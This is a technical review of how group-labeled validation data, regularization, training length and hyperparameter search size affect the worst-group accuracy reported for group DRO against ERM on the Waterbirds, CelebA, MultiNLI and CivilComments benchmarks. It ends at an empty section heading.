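# Group-labeled validation data and the worst-group accuracy gains reported for group DRO

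## Worst-group accuracy, group DRO and where group labels are used

Researchers use group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) to train classifiers when a model does well on average but badly on some identifiable part of the data. For example, a model may do badly on photographs of waterbirds over land when nearly all the waterbirds in its training set appear over water. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all training examples, so a rare kind of example has little influence on the model. Group DRO instead minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

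Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied group DRO to large neural networks and reported large gains in worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the figures were 47.8% and 88.9%. The gain on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, was smaller, from 66.4% to 77.7%. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. A results table in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still lists the same group DRO figures for Waterbirds and CelebA.

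When a paper reports that group DRO beats ERM by 20 points or more, part of the margin may come from how the models were chosen rather than from the objective. Training a neural network produces many candidate models, one for each combination of hyperparameters and stopping point. Researchers usually choose which one to report by checking accuracy on each group in held-out data, which requires group labels. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, also trained ERM on Waterbirds. With the same loss function but a different hyperparameter search, they got 85.5% on the worst group, almost 22 points above the earlier ERM figure.

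### Groups and the two objectives

Every example in these datasets has an input x, a class label y and an attribute a. The attribute is a property, such as background or gender, that correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it. A group is one combination of class and attribute, so two classes and two attribute values make four groups. A group label is an annotation that identifies an example's group. The model predicts y from x alone and never receives the group label as an input.

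Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where that accuracy is lowest:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(\theta)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \Pr\big(f_\theta(x)=y \mid g\big)$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, f its prediction and 𝒢 the set of groups. In practice, researchers compute accuracy on each group's test examples and report the lowest.

To compare the two training objectives, it helps to write the average loss of a single group first. If group g has n_g of the n training examples, and ℓ is the loss on one example, then

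$$L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

ERM minimizes the average over all examples, which is the same thing as an average of the group losses weighted by group size:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

Group DRO replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

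$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in\mathcal G}\ L_g(\theta)$$

The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so it carries 1.2% of the weight under ERM, and a model can do badly on all 56 with little effect on its average loss. Under group DRO, those images determine the whole objective whenever their average loss is the highest of any group, regardless of the group's size. No mixture of the groups can have a higher average loss than the worst group in it. A low worst-group loss therefore means that the average loss stays low however the groups' proportions change, but not necessarily under a shift that the chosen groups fail to describe.

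Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it exponentially with the group's current loss. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight.

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so the two objectives differ only when regularization keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly. The published image results come from a search that also included an adjusted objective, which adds a term C/√n_g to each group's loss. This term pushes training toward small groups, which tend to have a wider gap between training and test performance. C is another hyperparameter to choose.

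### The four datasets

Most of the evidence in this literature comes from four datasets, which are still in use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) and *ProME* (2026) both evaluate on three of them. Researchers normally fine-tune a pretrained network, typically ResNet-50 for the images and a BERT-family model for the text.

| Dataset | Classes | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
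|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird, landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Blond, not blond | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word (0.7%) |
| CivilComments | Toxic, non-toxic | Mention of any of eight demographic identities | 269,038 | Toxic comments mentioning "other religions" (about 0.4%, going by the test set) |

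Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another, with oceans and lakes as the water backgrounds and two kinds of forest as the land backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each bird type appears on its matching background. The set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, they split each bird type evenly between the backgrounds. The table of counts in Idrissi and colleagues lists the 56 as landbirds on water, but its row and column labels for this dataset appear to be swapped. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) puts waterbirds at 23% of the training examples, which fits a total of 1,113 (1,057 plus 56).

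CelebA consists of real photographs, and the task is to tell whether the person has blond hair. In the training data, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. Blond men are the only rare group of the four. Women who are not blond also go against the association between being female and being blond, but they are the largest group, with 71,629 images. Accordingly, ERM does poorly only on blond men. The ERM model of Liu and colleagues classified 47.2% of them correctly, compared with at least 89% of every other group.

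MultiNLI is a test of natural language inference in which the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Contradictions make up 76% of the training pairs with such a word and 30% of the pairs without one, a side effect of how crowdworkers produced the data. But only about 7% of the pairs contain a negation word, so the shortcut helps a classifier much less often than the background does in Waterbirds. The worst group also need not be the smallest. Liu and colleagues' ERM model scored 80.4% on the smallest group, entailments with a negation word, and 67.9% on neutral pairs with one.

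The version of CivilComments in general use comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models on data that differ from their training data. The task is to detect toxic comments on online articles. Crowdworkers also marked whether each comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Pairing each identity with each of the two classes gives 16 groups. These overlap, since a comment can mention several identities, and they leave out comments that mention none. *WILDS* gives group sizes for the test set, where the smallest group has 520 of 133,782 comments, and describes the training proportions as similar.

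Overlapping groups are a problem for group DRO, which assumes that each example belongs to exactly one group. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it on four coarser groups, defined by toxicity and by whether a comment mentions any identity, but evaluated it on the original 16. Idrissi and colleagues count 12,731 training comments in the smallest coarse group, far more than the 56 waterbirds in the rare group discussed earlier. A group DRO result on CivilComments is weaker evidence about the objective because training minimizes the worst loss over one set of groups, while the test measures the worst accuracy over another.

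### How a model gets chosen

A configuration is one setting of the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the weight penalty and the batch size. Suppose that researchers try a set H of configurations and save the model after every epoch, meaning every pass through the training data. Call the model from configuration h after epoch t θ_{h,t}. Model selection then picks

$$(h^*,t^*)=\arg\max_{h\in H,\ 1\le t\le t_{\max}}\ S\big(\theta_{h,t};\,D_{\mathrm{val}}\big)$$

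where D_val is the validation set and S is a score computed on it. The published number is the test accuracy of that one model. *WILDS* describes the procedure in two steps, first the best epoch for each configuration and then the best configuration, but with the same score in both steps the outcome is identical.

The choice of S decides which labels selection needs. In group-label selection, S is worst-group accuracy:

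$$S_{\mathrm{group}}(\theta)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathrm{Acc}_g(\theta;D_{\mathrm{val}})$$

Label-free selection uses class labels but no group labels. S might be average accuracy or worst-class accuracy, the minimum accuracy over classes. The scores can rank the same models very differently. On CelebA, if a model improves on blond men and gets slightly worse on everyone else, its S_group rises but its average accuracy falls, because blond men are a very small share of the data.

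A published worst-group accuracy therefore depends on the training objective, the set H and the score S. The difference between two methods' accuracies isolates the effect of the objective only if both methods had comparable searches and the same score. The original comparison meets the second condition, at least for the stopping point, because Sagawa and colleagues evaluated every benchmark model, including ERM, at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Group labels therefore helped choose the stopping point for ERM's 63.7% on Waterbirds, so a lack of them at that step does not explain the gap of nearly 28 points.

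In later work, Liu and colleagues also used worst-group validation accuracy to tune all the models they trained and decide when to stop training, as did Idrissi and colleagues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) follows the same convention, explicitly referring to the 2019 paper.

### Three uses of group labels

An experiment can use group labels in three places. Group DRO uses them in the training loss, which requires annotating the entire training set. Using them in the selection score S requires annotating only the validation set, which is two to ten times smaller in these benchmarks. The final test score always uses them, because worst-group accuracy can't be measured without knowing the groups. The test set's group labels don't influence the method as long as researchers choose their model before looking at the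 test results.

Liu and colleagues' Just Train Twice (JTT) uses group labels in the selection score but not in the loss. It first trains an ordinary ERM model for a few epochs and collects the training examples that this model misclassifies. It then trains a second model on the full training set, with each collected example repeated several times.

A briefly trained model learns the easy shortcut first, so its errors should gather in the groups where the shortcut fails. Just Train Twice checked this against the true groups and found that the errors on Waterbirds included 87.5% of the worst group's training examples. Those examples made up 19.1% of the errors but 1.2% of the training data. JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 72.6% for the paper's own ERM model. JTT has two hyperparameters, the length of the first training run and the number of times the errors are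 repeated in the second, and it is the same as ERM when the errors appear only once. The paper chose both by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

The table shows where each method uses group labels under the usual benchmark practice.

| Method | In the training loss | In the selection score S | In the test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | Yes | Yes |
| JTT | No | Yes | Yes |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | Yes |

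The middle column is easy to miss in published comparisons. The main results table in Liu and colleagues has a column for group labels in the training set, with "No" for both ERM and JTT, but the paper describes the validation labels only in the text. Some recent papers are more explicit. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* uses separate marks for labels used in training and labels used only for tuning and early stopping, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* also distinguishes training from validation labels. *ProME*, however, lists ERM among the methods without access to validation groups. "ERM" therefore refers to at least two procedures that use the same loss but select the model differently.

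The term "group DRO" is similarly ambiguous. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran 20 algorithms under three conditions: attributes known in both the training and validation sets, in the validation set only, and in neither. Group DRO needs training attributes to define its groups, so without them they treated each class as a group and minimized the worst class loss. Group DRO results obtained this way come from a different objective than the one in the formula above.

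*WILDS* acknowledges that ERM can use group labels through model selection, but calls this use implicit and mild. Idrissi and colleagues instead conclude that attribute labels matter most for model selection and much less during training. They have stronger evidence, because they removed group labels from the selection score on all four datasets and measured the loss in accuracy. The comparison of validation sets in *WILDS* leaves out CivilComments, the only one of the four that belongs to the *WILDS* collection.

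## Why training length and regularization decide worst-group accuracy

Model selection can change a published worst-group accuracy by tens of points because the candidate models differ by that much. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO models on CelebA for 1 and 50 epochs with the same settings. Worst-group accuracy was 88.3% after one epoch and 41.1% after 50, while average accuracy differed by only 2.9 points. The way training losses change as a large network fits its training set helps explain this gap.

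### When every training loss is near zero

ResNet-50 has millions of parameters, and Waterbirds has 4,795 training images. After enough epochs the network classifies every one of those images correctly, with a loss close to zero on each. Losses are never negative, so a low average loss limits how high the loss on any one group can be:

$$L_g(\theta)\ \le\ \frac{n}{n_g}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

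The training set is about 86 times as large as the group of 56 waterbirds on land (n/n_g ≈ 86), so if the average training loss is 0.0001, the average loss on those 56 images is at most 0.0086. As the average loss goes to zero, so does the highest group loss. A model with near-zero average loss is therefore close to the minimum of both the ERM and group DRO objectives, and the choice between them makes little difference.

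That model can still fail on new photographs of waterbirds over land. A group's loss on new data is its training loss plus a generalization gap, δ_g:

$$L_g^{\mathrm{test}}(\theta)=L_g(\theta)+\delta_g(\theta)$$

When every L_g is near zero, the differences between groups come almost entirely from δ_g, which appears in neither objective. Idrissi and colleagues use a synthetic linear problem to show how a large gap arises. The problem has one misleading feature, one reliable feature and 1,200 noise features. Their ERM model separated most examples by the misleading feature, which was easier to learn than the reliable one, and used the noise to memorize the exceptions. Noise does not repeat in new data, so the model did poorly on the rare groups at test time.

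The two kinds of regularization that matter here are early stopping and an ℓ2 penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss to discourage large parameters. With enough of either, the network can't bring every training loss to zero, and lowering the loss on the common groups may raise it on a rare one. That change can improve ERM's objective, but it worsens group DRO's if the rare group already has the highest loss. Regularization also shrinks δ_g, so a low training loss on the worst group is more likely to carry over to the test set.

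### Results at three levels of regularization

Sagawa and colleagues compared the two objectives at three settings. At the default setting, they trained for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, both with a penalty of λ = 0.0001, and for 20 epochs on MultiNLI with no penalty. For the strong penalty, they raised λ to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, and lowered the learning rate to keep training stable. For early stopping, they changed only the number of epochs from the default, to one on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. Each cell below gives training accuracy and then test accuracy, in percent.

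| Setting | Dataset | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 100.0 / 97.3 | 100.0 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 |
| Default | CelebA | 100.0 / 94.8 | 100.0 / 94.7 | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 |
| Default | MultiNLI | 99.9 / 82.5 | 99.3 / 82.0 | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 97.6 / 95.7 | 99.1 / 96.6 | 35.7 / 21.3 | 97.5 / 84.6 |
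| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.7 / 95.8 | 95.0 / 93.5 | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 86.2 / 93.8 | 80.1 / 93.2 | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 91.3 / 94.6 | 87.5 / 91.8 | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 91.5 / 82.8 | 86.1 / 81.4 | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 |

The default rows for CelebA and MultiNLI fit the zero-loss argument well. Both objectives produce near-perfect training accuracy on every group, and their worst-group test accuracies differ by less than a point. Waterbirds does not fit, because group DRO leads there by 16.9 points even though both models classify every training image correctly. A model can reach perfect accuracy while its loss is still above zero, so the two runs may not have reached the point where the objectives agree. Sagawa and colleagues describe the default models as performing similarly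 under both objectives, which is true for CelebA and MultiNLI but not for Waterbirds.

With a strong penalty, the ERM model on Waterbirds classified 97.6% of all training images correctly but only 35.7% of those in the worst group. Group DRO, also with a strong penalty, classified 97.5% of its worst training group correctly, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test set.

The same regularization that raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy lowered ERM's. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 60.0% at the default setting, 21.3% with the strong penalty, and 6.7% when training stopped after one epoch. When both methods share a setting, the choice of setting can therefore make group DRO's lead look small or very large. The next table subtracts ERM's worst-group test accuracy from group DRO's. The last column compares the methods using the setting that gave each its best test score.

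| Dataset | Default | Strong penalty | Early stopping | Each method at its own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 16.9 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 26.0 |
| CelebA | 0.0 | 48.9 | 63.3 | 47.2 |
| MultiNLI | 0.7 | not reported | 11.7 | 11.7 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO's lead in worst-group accuracy is three times as large after one epoch as it is when each method's best results are compared. The better-known figures of 63.7% and 91.4% don't exaggerate the lead in this way, because Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopping points for each method separately.

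Even for group DRO, more regularization does not always help. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalties from 0.01 to 10, and none gave better worst-group accuracy than no penalty. Only early stopping helped there. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty left a gap between training and test accuracy of 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. The group adjustment C/√n_g, which puts more emphasis on small groups, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The best value of C on the validation set was 2. At C = 4, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

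### What theory proves about reweighting

Group DRO assigns weights to groups, which makes it one of many reweighting methods. Theorists have studied what such weights do when a model can fit all its training data.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which predicts the class from the sign of w·x. Suppose that some w puts every training example on the correct side. Multiplying w by a larger and larger constant then lowers the logistic loss without end, so w never settles, although its direction can. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent this direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, the one that keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary:

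$$\hat w=\arg\min_{w}\ \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i$$

Here y_i is +1 or −1. Let m_i = y_i w·x_i be the margin of example i. For large margins the logistic loss is close to exp(−m_i), so the examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, come to dominate the gradient as w grows. Giving an example the weight q_i changes its loss to

$$q_i\,e^{-m_i}=e^{-(m_i-\log q_i)}$$

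Weighting an example is therefore equivalent to shifting its margin by a fixed amount, about 4.5 for a weight of 86. That shift matters while margins are around 5 and hardly at all once they are in the hundreds. If w is not penalized, the margins grow without limit, and fixed positive weights have no effect on its final direction. A penalty on w stops that growth, so the shift continues to matter.

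Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that on separable data such weights affect how quickly gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction but not the direction itself. When no linear classifier can separate the data, the weights do change the solution. On separable data, the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps. If anything similar holds for deep networks, a 300-epoch run on Waterbirds, which is about 11,000 steps, could stop far from its limit. That would be one explanation for the 16.9-point gap at the default setting.

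Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether deep networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relation to that number. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, slightly more than the 78% agreement between runs with the same weights and different random seeds. Fine-tuning BERT on pairs of sentences gave a similar pattern, but the effect of extreme weights took over 100 epochs to stabilize, while researchers normally fine-tune BERT for only three or four.

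An ℓ2 penalty restored some of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. This is what one would expect from the linear case, since dropout doesn't penalize large parameters. The exception was a residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network. In that network the weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, and the effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalization. The ResNet-50 models in the group DRO experiments also use batch normalization, so this exception may apply to the main image benchmarks.

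Group DRO's weights change during training, which takes it outside the results for fixed weights. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to changing weights. Their argument is easiest to follow for linear regression with more parameters than examples:

1. Each training step adds some combination of the inputs x_1, …, x_n to the parameters. The weights change the proportions, but they can't introduce any other direction.
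2. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one parameter vector is both reachable in this way and a perfect fit to the data.
3. Any weighting that drives the training loss to zero must therefore end at that vector, which is also where ERM ends from the same starting point.

They proved a similar result for fully connected networks in the limit of very large width, where training behaves almost like that of a linear model. They also showed that if a penalized model still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by an amount on the order of √ε. A penalty therefore has to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before the choice of weights can matter. In a demonstration with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO converged to the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1 and to different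 ones with a penalty of 10.

These proofs leave out much of what happens in the benchmarks:

- **Classification.** The result for wide networks without a penalty covers regression only. With a classification loss the parameters grow without limit, and the approximation by a linear model breaks down. Zhai and colleagues prove the unpenalized classification result only for linear models.
- **The networks.** Researchers fine-tune pretrained networks of ordinary width, often with batch normalization. The text models normally use a variant of the Adam optimizer, and Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam changes which solution training approaches. Byrd and Lipton nevertheless saw the effect of weights fade with Adam as well.
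- **The weights.** The proofs for unpenalized training assume that the weights settle at positive values. For group DRO, Zhai and colleagues checked this only in small experiments.
- **Stopping early.** The theorems describe the end of very long training, whereas the best group DRO models often come from the first few epochs.

The theory also does not show that group DRO generalizes better when the weights do matter. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies on realistic data in which reweighting methods did not significantly beat ERM, even with early stopping.

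Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two large classes apart by step 40, but the two small ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. For a simplified model with a squared loss, they derived that the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the training labels, and that distinctions between large classes are stronger by a factor of about √R, where R is the ratio of class sizes. Suitable weights make the learning times roughly equal but don't change the final model. The analysis concerns imbalanced classes rather than groups, but it suggests why weights can help at epoch 1 and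 make no difference at epoch 300.

The weights also matter throughout training if the model is too small to fit all the training data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies this case by retraining only the last layer of a network, using more examples than the layer has parameters.

### How worst-group accuracy rises and falls

Idrissi and colleagues tracked worst-group accuracy throughout training, for up to 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and seven on the two text datasets. Besides ERM, JTT and group DRO, they trained two simple baselines that use group labels. Group reweighting samples training examples so that, on average, each batch contains equal numbers from every group. Group subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images.

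Worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined under group DRO and group reweighting, but stayed much steadier under group subsampling, especially on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, the best group DRO model came from about epoch 6 with a penalty of 1, and the best ERM model from about epoch 257 with a penalty of 0.001. On CelebA, the best group DRO model also came earlier, at about epoch 15 compared with epoch 40 for ERM, but ERM had the larger penalty, 0.1 compared with 0.0001. Group DRO therefore did not consistently need a stronger penalty than ERM across the two datasets.

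The CelebA results also show that regularization need not hurt ERM. With a penalty of 0.1, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model reached 37.8% worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues' best ERM model used the same nominal penalty but a learning rate ten times higher, and it reached 79.7% at an epoch they chose with group labels. The effect of a penalty depends on the other hyperparameters and on when training stops.

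To measure how much the methods rely on regularization, Idrissi and colleagues repeated the selection with only the weakest penalty, 0.0001, and no early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets. The third column is the first column minus the reported drop.

| Method | With regularization | Drop | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 9.4 | 64.1 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 9.9 | 64.2 |
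| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 12.0 | 66.4 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 1.5 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 10.3 | 70.2 |

Group DRO goes from 1.7 points ahead of group subsampling to 7.1 points behind it. The max-margin result suggests why. Positive weights leave every support vector in place, but discarding examples is likely to remove some, which changes the classifier even without regularization. Byrd and Lipton found the same contrast in image experiments, where removing examples from a class changed the network's predictions and reweighting the loss did not undo the change. A short reweighted run partly resembles subsampling, because within a few epochs it is likely to have drawn nearly all the rare examples, many of them repeatedly, but only some of the common ones.

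The comparison with ERM is less favorable to the theory. Group DRO leads ERM by 7.0 points with regularization and 6.1 points without it, although the linear results imply that the two methods should converge. The test is imperfect, however, because Idrissi and colleagues still chose the learning rate and batch size, the weakest penalty was not zero, and seven epochs may be too few for the text models to approach any limit.

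Similar declines occur when researchers balance classes rather than groups. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained without early stopping, for about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA. With class-balanced sampling or class weights, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed until it was no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the rare group within the smaller class, such as blond men, whose images appear far more often in training or count for far more in the loss when classes are balanced. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to mitigate the collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found a similar pattern when training with balanced groups, although balancing groups still consistently improved worst-group accuracy.

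A stopping point that works in one setup may not work in another. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO, starting from networks already trained with ERM, often needed several hundred epochs, and sometimes over a thousand, to become stable. The one-epoch rule from the original Waterbirds experiment would have stopped these runs long before that.

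### Which epoch each score picks

A hypothetical training run shows how the choice of score interacts with a decline in worst-group accuracy. In this run, 95% of the validation examples belong to a majority group and 5% to a minority group, and a researcher saves the model at three points.

| Epoch | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 | 87.8 |
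| 20 | 95 | 78 | 94.2 |
| 100 | 99 | 60 | 97.1 |

Selecting by average accuracy picks the model from epoch 100, while selecting by worst-group accuracy picks the model from epoch 1. Both models come from the same run with the same objective, but their minority accuracies differ by 24 points. Between epochs 20 and 100, minority accuracy falls by 18 points and majority accuracy rises by only 4. Average accuracy still rises because a point of majority accuracy counts 19 times as much as a point of minority accuracy.

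In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, group DRO on CelebA had higher average test accuracy after 50 epochs than after one (94.7% versus 91.8%), but choosing between those two models by average accuracy would have given up 47.2 points of worst-group accuracy. With ERM on Waterbirds, average accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.3% between epoch 1 and epoch 300, and worst-group accuracy rose from 6.7% to 60.0%, so either measure would have led to choosing the later model.

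## How many settings each method was allowed to try

Researchers choose among configurations as well as epochs, and the best score tends to rise as they try more configurations, even if the extra ones are no better on average than the first few. If one method gets three tries and another gets fifty, some of the difference between their reported accuracies may come from the extra tries. The size of this effect depends on how much scores vary between configurations and whether the search includes settings that suit the method.

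### The expected best of k trials

Suppose that researchers draw k configurations at random, train one model with each, and keep the model with the highest validation score. Let F(x) be the probability that a single trial scores x or lower. The best of the k scores is at most x only if all k scores are, and for independent trials the probability of that is F(x)^k. The expected best score is therefore

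$$\mathbb E\big[\max(X_1,\dots,X_k)\big]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\;d\big(F(x)^k\big)$$

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report this quantity as a curve over k, in addition to the single best result of their search. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral equals μ + σe_k, where e_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the gains are:

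| Trials (k) | e_k | Expected best score, points above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |

A method with three trials would lose on average by 1.7 points to an equally good method with eight, and by 4.2 points to one with fifty. The benefit of each extra trial shrinks quickly, so the 42 trials after the eighth add only 2.5 points. These gains are proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the scores, and would be five times as large if σ were 15 points instead of 3.

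The calculation assumes that trials are independent draws from one distribution, which is true of random search but not of a hand-chosen grid or a search in which earlier results guide later choices. It also assumes that accuracies are normally distributed. They are only roughly so, because they can't exceed 100%, and extra trials add less near that ceiling. The formula describes the validation score, whereas papers report the test score. If the two are jointly normal with the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, fifty trials raise the expected test score by 5.4 points instead of 6.7. Finally, k counts only configurations, as Dodge and colleagues treat the choice of epoch as part of a single trial.

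The ranking of two methods can change with the number of settings tried. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network on a sentiment classification task. With fewer than 10 trials, logistic regression had the higher expected validation accuracy, and with more trials the network did. They conclude from such cases that if a method wins with a smaller budget of trials, giving it a larger one would not overturn the result, but if it wins with the larger budget, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. They also warn that equal numbers of trials do not make a comparison fair when the methods have different hyperparameters to search over. Readers often can't check any of this, since among fifty papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the bounds of the search.

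To estimate the curve from one finished search, Dodge and colleagues replace F with the observed distribution of scores. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the resulting estimate is too low on average. In one of their simulations, with 25 trials, the bias reversed the ranking of two networks. Their alternative removes the bias by averaging the maximum over every subset of n trials. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, apparently because they vary less. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) adds confidence bands, which are exact for the median of the best score when scores are continuous. The main group DRO papers publish only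 their best few results for each method, which are too few to estimate such a curve.

### The search behind the original results

For their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tried three ℓ2 penalties for ERM on each image dataset. For group DRO, they tried the same three penalties, plus five nonzero values of the group adjustment C. ERM does not use C because it would only add a constant to the average loss. They tested the nonzero values at only one penalty so that group DRO would not get many more configurations than ERM, since testing them at all three would have given it 18.

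| Dataset | Penalty (with its learning rate), both methods | Group DRO only | ERM trials | Group DRO trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.0001 (0.001), 0.1 (0.0001), 1.0 (0.00001) | C = 1 to 5 at penalty 1.0 | 3 | 8 |
| CelebA | 0.0001 (0.0001), 0.01 (0.0001), 0.1 (0.00001) | C = 1 to 5 at penalty 0.1 | 3 | 8 |
| MultiNLI | 0 (0.00002) | None | 1 | 1 |

They also trained a third method, group reweighting, with the same penalties as ERM. Worst-group test accuracies were as follows.

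| Dataset | ERM | Group reweighting | Group DRO | Group DRO's lead over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 27.7 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 11.3 |

Both methods had group labels at selection, so the five extra configurations could still have contributed to these leads, but they are too few to matter much. Under the normal model, going from three trials to eight raises the expected best accuracy by 0.58σ. A lead of 27.7 points would therefore require a σ of 48 points. The lead on CelebA would require a σ of 71 points, but accuracies between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 50.

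The extra settings tried for group DRO can explain only a small part of its gains over ERM. Without any adjustment, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA after one epoch at the weakest penalty, a configuration that ERM also tried. The adjustments can account for roughly 5 of the 27.7 points gained on Waterbirds and less than one of the 41.1 on CelebA. Group reweighting had as many trials as ERM and beat it by 24.3 points on Waterbirds and 35.5 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, ERM and group DRO had one configuration each, so an unequal search cannot explain that gap.

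Even with a similar number of trials, ERM may not have been tried at settings that suited it. Sagawa and colleagues used a batch size of 128 for every image model, and for each penalty they used the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, so the strongest penalty always came with the lowest learning rate. The search tested ERM at only three combinations of penalty and learning rate and did not measure how well it could perform at others.

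### Copied scores and larger grids

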